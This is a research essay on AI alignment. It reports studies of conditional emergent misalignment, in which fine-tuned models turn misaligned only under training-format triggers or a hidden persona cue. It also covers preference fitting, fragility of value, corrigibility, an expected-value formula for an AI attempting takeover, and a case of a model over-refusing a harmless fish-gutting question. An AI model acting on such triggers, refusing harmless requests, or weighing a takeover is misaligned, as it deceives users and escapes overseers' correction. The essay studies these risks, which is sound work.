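Several groups have tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good examples with the bad ones. Earlier work seemed to show that insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the data before emergent misalignment appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, also mixed the data and got similarly reassuring results with the usual questions. But when they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the format of the training examples, the misaligned answers returned.

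They found the same pattern in several other settings. In one, they trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user said that a fishing trip was boring, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue from training |
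|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good examples | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% good examples | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good examples | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a stated educational purpose | near 0 | 7.1% |

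The last row revises one of the controls in the original study. GPT-4.1 models that had written insecure code for a class looked normal until Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as part of preparing class materials. With GPT-4o, the same framing produced only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers. In GPT-4.1, the user's good reason for wanting the code had kept the misalignment out of ordinary conversations without removing it.

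Inoculation prompting is another preventive method, in which developers add an instruction during training that gives a reason for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data that leads a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. The data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, and answers that fitted his biography. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked their name in the format of those questions. The researchers then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these almost never gave the name without the instruction but gave it nearly every time with it. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that the wording of the instruction mattered more than its meaning.

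These results fit neither prediction neatly. When the cue is present, the bad behaviour is connected across subjects, since a model trained on code or recipes also behaves badly when asked about marriage and money. But the model's behaviour with the cue is nearly independent of its behaviour without it. Dubiński and colleagues call this learning "conditional personas". Such a persona is very close to a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, although these models learned by imitating examples and not from reward. It also contains much more than the juice-shard does, since a Python format seems to activate most of a bad character.

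The connection may also run partly through how a model interprets a question. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports an experiment on this. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal representation of the training questions, on average, and then applied the same shift to unrelated questions in a model that had not been fine-tuned:

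h ← h + λs

Here s is the average shift and λ is its strength. Shifting only the representation of the question in this way made the answers misaligned considerably more often than a random shift of the same kind did. So a fine-tuned model may answer a question about boredom badly because it represents the question as the sort that gets bad answers. As with the cheese, it is hard to tell a change in what the network pursues from a change in how it represents its situation.

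### Whether a model's preferences form one system

Values could also be connected if they fit together on a single scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B. Because they might favour whichever option came first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

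They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 2, another outcome has 1, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time. The closer the fit, the more coherent the preferences.

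The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the traveller's with the train, bus and car. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility in just over 60 per cent of cases.

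The fitted scale showed preferences nobody had intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Its choices about money over time followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Such a curve allows the kind of reversal people show with $500 today and $505 tomorrow, so preferences that look coherent in one set of questions can still change with the dates.

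None of this shows that changing one preference would change the others. A woman can rank every meal and every concert consistently, then lose her taste for fish without liking Mozart any less. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by retraining a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. They report that the new preferences reduced the model's political bias and carried over to situations outside the training set. This is some evidence that the effects of training on stated values can spread in a desirable way, as the harmful effects of training on insecure code do. But they measured this largely through stated preferences about outcomes, which don't directly show how the model would act.

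Later work has questioned how stable such preferences are. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral choices, found that asking a question in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that didn't appear with a single phrasing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences among countries change with the deployment context. This dependence on context is a more serious problem than random noise. If a researcher questioned the girl with the juice-shard and the friendship-shard only in the kitchen, the resulting utility function would fit her answers very well but miss what she values elsewhere. Swapping the order of two options can't detect this problem, because the context stays the same.

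*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether the fitted preferences affect a model's work. The researchers gave each model pairs of otherwise identical writing tasks, telling it that success would bring about an outcome it had ranked high in one case and low in the other. Judges who did not know which was which found the work no better when the high-ranked outcome was at stake. A person who cared strongly about an outcome would probably have tried harder. The models may already have been doing their best in both cases, but the result counts against treating the fitted preferences as a general source of motivation. It also makes the 60 per cent figure look less important, since naming a favourite painting is itself a stated choice.

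### Two readings of emergent misalignment

When the insecure-code result first appeared, Yudkowsky saw it as a hopeful sign. If training a model to write insecure code also makes it cruel and dishonest, then good traits may be connected too, and developers who taught a model some of them might get others without having to list them. This would ease his old worry that human values have too many parts for anyone to specify.

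A later page on the site for the book If Anyone Builds It, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, is more reserved. It counts the result as only slightly good news, and mainly for AIs too weak to be dangerous. Its first reason is that the direction inside the model is probably not real goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. The page cites models' trouble with easy judgements, such as when Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

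The way Soligo and colleagues found their vector gives this reason some support. They compared answers that a judge model had rated as misaligned with those it had rated as aligned, so the vector can only reflect distinctions that the judge makes. They describe the general misalignment in their models as stereotypical evil, with extreme sexism, physical harm and claims that AIs are superior to people. A direction that separates such answers from ordinary ones may be no use where decent people disagree. However, nobody has steered a model along the vector in the good direction and found that it behaves badly, and a refusal about fish is evidence about one model's behaviour, not about its internal directions.

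The site's second reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it reliably. It describes language models as systems that switch between personas, and argues that the mechanism for selecting the persona is what matters. The work on cues supports this better than any evidence on the page. A model that behaved well on every standard question gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when it had to answer as a Python string. In that model, good behaviours were connected to each other and so were bad ones, and the format of the request determined which appeared.

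Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's first reading. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, training it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations reduced its misaligned answers to almost none without the cue and to 0.41 per cent with it. The conversations did not have to correct each kind of bad answer separately. In models like these, good behaviour seems to spread from the examples to other subjects, though some of the old tendency remains.

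### From correlated behaviour to the whole

If values really are connected, a system with some of them is more likely to have all of them. Suppose that human values had twenty components and that training gave a model each one with a probability of 0.9. If the components were independent, the chance of getting all twenty would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Suppose each of twenty components of good values has a 0.9 chance of being learned. If they are always learned or missed together, the chance of having all twenty is 0.9, compared with about 0.12 if they are independent. So if the insecure-code result extends to good behaviour, it is evidence about whether a system learns all the components as well as whether it learns some of them. But the improvement depends on every component being connected to the others. If nineteen are learned together and the twentieth is independent, with only a 0.1 chance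 of being learned, the chance of having all twenty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is lower than when all twenty are independent with a 0.9 chance each.

Researchers would have trouble noticing the twentieth component. They detect a connection by changing one behaviour and watching others change with it, which requires that the others vary. The correlation between two quantities is

ρ(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X × σ_Y)

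and if Y never varies, σ_Y is zero and the correlation is undefined. Suppose that a model gives no weight to the suffering of wild animals before fine-tuning, and none afterwards. The judge that scores its answers learned from similar text and gives it no weight either. Honesty, kindness and secure code could then rise and fall together in every experiment, and the missing concern would not appear in any of the results.

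## What it would take to have all of human values

A researcher can notice that a model gives no weight to wild animals only if they have some idea of what a complete set of values would contain. Writers on alignment have described a complete set in at least three ways: as a utility function that covers every human concern, as the values a person would hold after enough reflection, and as the wishes humanity would converge on. A system could have everything included under one of these descriptions and still lack much of what another includes.

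### Three candidates for the whole

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines human values as a utility function with hundreds of parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Yudkowsky argues against people who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles. Even if ten principles somehow gave the AI ten human drives, the copies would be rough, and the rest, U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, would be missing. The number 245 is only an illustration, and he concedes that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions.

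Turner chose the word "shard" partly because it suggests a piece of something larger. He guesses that the larger thing is the utility function that a person's shards would eventually converge on. Only shards the person endorses would count, so the reluctant smoker's craving would be excluded.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. By "volition" he means what someone would choose with a better understanding. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has followed Fred's decision but not his volition. CEV is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. CEV has definite content only where these predicted wishes agree.

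A person can want very different things after becoming more like the person they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Grown up further together" means the AI must also predict how people would influence one another, rather than what each would become alone.

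Agreement depends on how strong and consistent people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, consistent preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require more agreement before it makes something happen than before it prevents something. For example, if our distant descendants would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't urge people to eat more of it, but it should perhaps stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

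No single person has these values now. Fred doesn't know where the diamond is, and he also lacks other facts, arguments he has never heard, and the results of other people's reflection. His present values conflict with one another, as Yudkowsky thinks everyone's do. Yudkowsky says of himself, "I do not know the library of forces which compel me."

Fred might not recognise the answer. If he comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could say how an AI should behave, and that education could change him in different ways, leading to different answers. But his present values do settle some questions. He wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

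Yudkowsky starts from everyone's volition together, rather than each person's separately, because a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals. He thinks a purely individual procedure could never change the rules for how individuals affect one another, so its designers would have to get those rules right the first time. Such a procedure would also have trouble with babies, who may have no wish to grow into adults.

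Yudkowsky considers how a collective procedure could go wrong. If only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, the other 80 per cent might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but refuses to rule it out by adding a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own judgement on humanity. An AI could therefore have all of human values in this sense and still do things that many people alive today would find monstrous. A later article on the alignment reference site Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

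### Why people cannot list their own values

Even someone's present values are hard to write down. Pope and Turner explain this by the way shards become active. A person who devises a moral theory checks it against the situations she has in mind, and only the shards active in those situations can count against it. Write A(c) for the set of shards active in context c. A theory that she has checked in n contexts can be relied on to reflect, at most,

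A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₙ)

which is every shard that was active in at least one of them. A new context may activate a shard outside this set.

Suppose a woman walking home from a wedding decides to live by the rule "maximise joy". A month later, at her father's funeral, a friend offers her a pill that would make her joyful for the afternoon. She refuses, because she wants to grieve. She adds an exception for grief, and then reads about a man who is happy only because he wrongly believes that his family loves him. She wouldn't change places with him. In Pope and Turner's terms, two of her shards were inactive after the wedding. The funeral activated one that values an emotion other than joy, and the story activated one that values something outside the man's own mind.

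Philosophers call such cases counterexamples. The woman can keep looking for them, but she can't tell when she has found the last one, because she can't consult all her shards at once or imagine every context.

People were refuting moral theories with counterexamples long before shard theory, and other accounts of the mind also predict that such counterexamples will succeed. Sad people recall sad things more easily, so the woman may have valued grief all along and just not thought of it after the wedding. If so, a patient interviewer could compile a fairly good list of her values over a year. If Pope and Turner are right, the interviewer would also have to record how strongly each value counts in each of an unlimited number of contexts.

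### Describing values and acting on them

An AI might not need a list of human values if it could learn them from what people write and do. Whether language models have done this depends on what learning them means. It could mean that a model can describe human values, that it acts on them in the cases people have tested, or that it would act on them in every case. The first two don't prove the third. A fraudster can describe honesty very well, and a cashier who gives the right change whenever an inspector visits may still steal from an open safe when alone.

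In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had largely shown that a system can describe human values. He recalled a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually does what people intend and gives sensible answers to moral questions. Developers might soon be able to ask such a model how good any outcome is and get answers about as reliable as an average person's.

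Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had counted specifying human values among the hard tasks, and should now be more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that these researchers had expected AI never to understand them. He distinguished a usable specification from private understanding, since an AI that merely understood human values could lie about them or say nothing.

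Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting it to prefer those things. Rob Bensinger, of the same institute, answered Barnett's supporters that a program that asks GPT-4 what is good can be very short, but so can one that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers. That person can describe human values too, but nobody thinks the call would solve alignment.

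Other commenters on Barnett's essay found this unfair. They argued that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning. The model would indeed be a far more practical adviser, but the AI could still ignore it, so their reply doesn't answer Bensinger's main point.

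Barnett and his critics may also mean different things by "all of human values". He compares GPT-4's answers with the judgement of ordinary people today, and by that standard his case is strong. CEV is defined by what the same people would judge after learning and reflecting a great deal, and a model that answers like an average person could be far from that.

Work from 2022 showed clearly that a model able to describe values may not act on them. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of its model GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The larger model presumably contained at least as much information about what people want, but its training had not led it to give them what they wanted.

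Today's models often give answers that fit human values. In one example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to live on, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. Optimists writing in 2026 see such answers as evidence that developers can now give models human values by writing down principles in plain English and training on them. They concede that users can still trick models into dropping these values, and that most models only have to keep them until a conversation ends.

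Some of Barnett's readers asked why anyone should say that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Vojta Kovarik was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the important question was whether a powerful AI would care robustly. It would need to have no competing concerns, apply its values correctly in new situations, and keep to them when it pursued its goals much harder. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers built models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters. This view accepts that models act on human values in many tested cases but doubts that they would in every case, and that seems the right thing to doubt.

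*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a similar doubt about superintelligence (ASI). It acknowledges that "helpful" and "harmless" are human concepts, and that developers can select a persona with these qualities fairly easily. But it says that personas don't fully explain how AI behaves, and that relying on them is probably risky.

One reason for concern is that no kind superintelligence wrote any of the text that models learn from, so developers have no such persona to select. Fiction offers candidates, such as Old One, the Power that gave Pham his godshatter, but a model can learn from them only how a human novelist imagines such a mind. A better reply to the concern is that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. CEV faces the same problem, since it depends on predicting a wiser Fred who has never existed.

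### What tests can and cannot establish

Suppose an AI fails in a fraction p of the situations it will meet, and that developers test it on n of these situations, chosen at random. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI's failure rate p is 0.0003, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. Developers whose AI passes them all can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is lower than that. But an AI with a rate just below 0.0003 would still fail nearly 3,000 times a day if it handled ten million requests a day.

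In practice, developers can't choose tests at random from everything an AI will encounter. They write tests for situations they have thought of, and a more capable system will face others. Even small differences from the tests matter, as with the fine-tuned models that behaved well on the usual questions but badly when they had to answer as a Python string. *Can we ever ensure AI alignment if we can only test AI* adds that a test examines only the persona a model has adopted, so the results may not apply to its other personas. The essay suggests that nobody could ever be reasonably confident of having aligned an AI smarter than humans. This goes too far if developers have evidence besides tests. Engineers trust bridges they haven't tested under every possible load because they also understand steel, though nobody yet understands neural networks that well.

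A missing value that nobody has thought of causes a more basic problem. How much a passed test should raise confidence in completeness depends on the ratio

P(pass | complete) / P(pass | incomplete)

If a complete system always passes and an incomplete one has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each test, then 100 passes multiply the odds of completeness by 1 / 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. But if none of the tests involves the missing value, the incomplete system also passes them all, and no number of passes changes the odds.

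The history of moral opinion makes this a practical worry. Yudkowsky says that in 1800, even most American opponents of slavery would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If they had written tests for an AI, they would probably have left it out or marked acceptance of these marriages as a mistake. An AI could have passed every test while lacking a concern for equality that many people now consider basic. People writing tests today may have gaps in their values that will look just as obvious in 2200.

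Evidence against completeness is easier to find. If a value disappears when someone rephrases a question, that suggests there are other gaps. To look for evidence in favour, developers could leave a value they know about, such as respect for privacy, out of a model's fine-tuning and then test for it. If they did this with twenty values in turn and the model still acted on nineteen of them, they would have some reason to expect that it had also picked up values they had never considered. Emergent misalignment is a hint that values can spread in this way. However, a model may have learned about privacy from the many things people have written about it, and it can't learn as easily about a concern that nobody has yet put into words.

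Knowing how a system works internally would also help, especially if it showed that a value affects kinds of decisions nobody has tested. One commenter on Barnett's essay would accept that a complete emulation of a human brain really had preferences. But that would establish only that the emulation cared about something. It would have one person's values, with the same gaps.

### Whether completeness is the right demand

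No human has all of human values, so it may be unreasonable to ask an AI to have them all. Barnett thinks it is, and treats CEV as a hope for an ideal world, not as the minimum people need to survive. He quotes Yudkowsky explaining that he calls alignment lethally difficult because developers don't know how to build a powerful AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not because an AI must match exact human values. The two therefore agree that survival may require much less than all of human values, but disagree about how hard the smaller task is.

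Yudkowsky's CEV proposal doesn't require programmers to know all of human values. They need a starting procedure good enough to work out what humanity would want in its place, and the procedure can then rewrite or replace itself. It doesn't have to predict every person in detail either. It might be enough to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the young AI would leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer the procedure once it is running, but lets them switch it off at any point before a final decision to let it run.

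Alignment researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky says he would rather give a superintelligence a value like corrigibility than a language model's picture of human moral opinion. He thinks corrigibility is harder to learn from human text because people don't have this value themselves. Another commenter replies that people write about corrigibility often enough for a model to learn the idea. That is surely true, but a model that can explain corrigibility may still resist being switched off.

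A corrigible system needs much less than the whole. Write k for its willingness to accept correction. In place of a claim about every part of human values, its developers need

∀c : k is active in c

This is still a claim about every context, including those in which the AI expects a correction to stop it from doing something it values. Tests can't fully establish it, for the same reasons as before. Correction also helps only if people notice the mistake and know what would be better. The Americans of 1800 might have made an AI's views on marriage worse by correcting them.

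The comparison with humans is a better argument for making an AI corrigible than for relying on incomplete values alone. People with serious gaps in their values usually do limited harm because others can argue with them, refuse to help them or lock them up. An AI with similar gaps and much more power would escape those checks unless it accepted them.

An AI might also fill the gaps in its own values. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports the hopes of davidad, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, who thinks that some models are already "in basin". The term compares them to a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a basin wherever it is released. He expects that these models will, more likely than not, stay aligned as they reflect and improve. If he is right, a system could begin with incomplete values and acquire more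 of them as it reflects.

But such a system, like Turner's diamond-making AI, would judge each change by the values it already had. An AI that gave no weight to wild animals would see nothing wrong with a revision that still ignored them. It could come to care about them only if something else it valued, such as compassion for people or consistency in its own reasoning, led it to consider who else can suffer.

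## What is lost when an optimiser has only some of the values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future created by an AI with nearly all human values might still be almost worthless. He imagined a mind that lacked only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Each replay would be wonderful, and nobody in that future would object to the next one, but Yudkowsky expects readers to feel that nearly everything worth having has gone.

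This claim became known as the fragility of value. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists Yudkowsky's other examples. An AI that didn't value contact with reality might place everyone in a pleasant simulation, and one that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody experiences anything. Yudkowsky writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would. Elsewhere he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just a few such qualities. So he allows that a few of the right values could be worth a great deal, even in a mind that was otherwise strange to us.

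Some early critics thought boredom was a poor example, because any capable AI would need something like it. A gold-mining machine, for instance, would fail if it never looked for new deposits. Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration eventually ends. A diner who tries a thousand restaurants and then eats at the best one for a billion years has explored efficiently. But humans want variety in some things, though not in breathing, even when they already know the best option. An AI's useful habit of exploring would therefore only partly match human boredom.

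On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that a mind can share most of our desires and still produce a catastrophe. Yudkowsky no longer offers it as a forecast, if he ever did. He and Soares call it implausible, because engineers skilled enough to give a superintelligence every good value except a love of novelty could almost certainly keep it from acting until they had finished.

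### When an objective leaves something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, and a machine maximises a proxy objective that covers only some of those attributes. Under certain conditions, optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

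A small example shows what kind of conditions matter. Suppose a town has ten hectares to divide between housing, a, and parks, b, and that its residents have the utility function

U = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10

The town gives the decision to a program that counts only housing. The table shows what happens as the program converts parks into housing, and includes two other utility functions the residents might have had.

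| Housing | Parks | ln a + ln b | √a + √b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 | 10 |

The program makes the same omission in all three cases, but the residents' loss differs. With the logarithms, their utility falls without limit as the parks disappear. With the square roots, they lose at most 29 per cent of it, even if the town has no parks. With the plain sum, they lose nothing, because a hectare of housing fully makes up for a hectare of park.

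The damage also depends on the program's situation. If housing and parks did not compete for land, the program would have no reason to remove the parks. If houses flooded without parks to absorb the rain, it would keep some parks to protect them. If it stopped at six hectares of housing, the residents would have a utility of 3.18 in the first case, almost as much as at the best point. An incomplete objective is most dangerous when the omitted thing uses resources the system could use for its goal, does not contribute to that goal, and can't be replaced, and when nothing makes the system stop.

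Early results can be misleading. While the program increases housing from one hectare to five, the residents' utility rises too. A trial that ended there would correctly show that the program was benefiting them, but it would miss the harm that begins when further increases in housing lower their utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they can update the objective over time. The residents could add parks to the program's objective when they noticed that parks were disappearing, provided that the program did not prevent the change.

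An objective with the wrong weights is much less dangerous than one with a missing term. Suppose the program did count parks, but gave housing four times the weight:

proxy = 0.8 ln a + 0.2 ln b

Its best plan is then eight hectares of housing and two of parks, which gives the residents a utility of 2.77. However hard the program optimises, it will never build on those last two hectares of parks, because losing them would now lower its score on its own objective.

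Yudkowsky's claim that one blow can shatter all value requires human values to combine more like a product than a sum, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. Suppose people have twenty values and twenty units of resources, and each value contributes the square root of the resources spent on it. Splitting the resources equally gives a total of 20. If an AI leaves out one value and splits them equally among the other nineteen, the total is still about 19.5. But if the twenty contributions were multiplied together, leaving out one value would make the result zero.

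Consciousness probably works like a factor in a product, since it's hard to say what good anything else does if nobody experiences it. A taste for liquorice surely works like a term in a sum. Boredom is less clear, because a perfect day repeated forever would be a great disappointment compared with what the future might have held, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe.

### How far the argument reaches

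The town's program can change only one thing, but a powerful AI would search through a vast number of possible futures. Alignment researchers see a further danger in this, called extremal Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Carlsmith explains that a slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one on familiar options, but a harder search reaches unfamiliar options, where the two may no longer agree. The option that scores highest on the wrong function could then be no better than one picked at random.

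Suppose each plan's true worth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and an AI scores each plan by its worth plus an error. The error is zero for 999 plans in 1,000 and can be anything up to a million for the rest. If the AI chooses the highest-scoring of ten plans, probably none of them will have an error, and its choice will be worth about 9 on average. If it chooses from a million plans, about a thousand will have errors, and the winner will almost always be the plan with the largest error. That plan will be worth about 5 on average, the same as a plan picked at random. But if no error could be larger than 1, the AI could search all million plans and choose one worth nearly 10. Searching more plans leads to a worse choice in this way only if the errors can be much larger than the real differences in worth.

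Carlsmith says the general argument isn't airtight, and its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly. Removing consciousness from a list of values is not a small change, even though it may be only one item on the list.

The argument isn't specific to AI, so it should also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in a simulation with no contact with reality. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Even utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each might find the galaxies optimised by the others worthless. Carlsmith quotes the blogger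 Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city but end up on opposite sides of the map.

If the argument is right, most people would make a disaster of the future by one another's standards. A person might also have to distrust her own future self, because reading more books or falling in love could change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and expects that many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. If he is right, small differences in values don't always ruin the future, and it would help to know which ones do.

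In later work he separates several claims that people often confuse. One is that two agents whose values differ slightly after they have settled them by reflection would each find the other's ideal future nearly worthless. Another is that two people who start out slightly different will end up with different values when they reflect. Either could be true without the other. If reflection led nearly everyone to the same values, the fragility of those values wouldn't matter much, because almost nobody would end up with slightly different ones. A person needs both claims to conclude that her neighbour's ideal future would look nearly worthless to her.

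Carlsmith also asks how strong the optimisation has to be. Even mild enthusiasm for paperclips produces little that people want, but paperclips are far from human values. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness and honesty might act almost exactly like one with the right idea until it had very unusual options. Carlsmith has not found a strong reason to think that many different agents, none with the right values, would shape a safer future than a single agent would, though many people feel that they would.

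Fragility also affects what an AI stands to gain by taking control. Suppose that a future run by the AI is worth T to it, one run by humans is worth H, and a failed attempt to take over is worth nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI gains from trying when

p × T > H

Suppose an AI values a future it controls at 100 and a failed takeover at 0. If its values are as fragile as human values are supposed to be, it may find a future run by humans nearly worthless, so even a small chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. If it values the human future at 60, it gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power might make such conflicts less likely, which they would do by raising the value to the AI of a future without a takeover.

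### Matching a little of everything

Pope takes the boredom example as advice about training AI. In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he compares two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a human copyist could. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, the photograph lacks it, while the copyist's version comes close. Pope calls these partial matches. He wants developers to imitate the process by which people acquire values, because the result might include values that nobody thought to ask for.

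The town example shows why this could be a good trade. The photograph is like the program that counts housing perfectly and ignores parks, and the copy is like the program that counts both but gives them the wrong weights. The second program measures what the residents want from housing less accurately, but it's far safer to run.

Filan points out that good cameras are much easier to find than good painters, and that a camera gives finer control over everything it can record. Pope replies that the analogy fails because nobody has a working camera. The alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, can't yet produce capable systems, let alone ones with precisely specified values.

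Pope's plan works only if training resembles human learning in the ways that matter. He argues that people's values are surprisingly robust. Blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, though they learn from very different information and evolution probably did little to prepare them for blindness. This is good evidence that people can learn kindness without one major source of information. But blind people still have human reward circuitry, bodies and families. An AI has none of these, so we don't know how well it would learn the same values.

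Later in the interview, Pope says that an AI doesn't need to reproduce anyone's values exactly. He thinks it mainly needs to want to keep being good. He expects that to be fairly simple to learn, even though working out what is good in a particular case is complicated. He hopes developers can get close enough that AIs "don't literally kill us all". Yudkowsky asks for much more in his 2009 essay, because he is concerned with how much of the future's potential worth survives.

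### Whether a tiny amount of kindness is likely

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that even one that killed nobody would probably be a mistake. But he objects to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

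Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean a concern that whatever weak agents happen to exist should get what they want. People have a little of this towards cows. They kill cows to achieve other goals, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Christiano estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of weak creatures. He understands Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds it striking that they are so sure AIs will be a million times less kind, since humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe.

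His argument also relies on how many different things people care about. Humans, he writes, have "tons of diverse shards of preference-on-reflection", meaning preferences that they would keep after thinking them over. If an AI's preferences are similarly messy, there are more chances for one of them to be kind. With n preferences, each with an independent chance q of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

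1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one preference is kind, is one in 10,000, a mind with a hundred preferences has about a 1 per cent chance of having at least one kind preference. A mind with 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and one with 100,000 is almost certain to have one. These figures assume that the preferences are independent. If training on a single reward produced them all, a hundred thousand preferences might give little more chance of kindness than one. The preferences would also have to survive the AI's reflection, which might merge most of them into something simpler.

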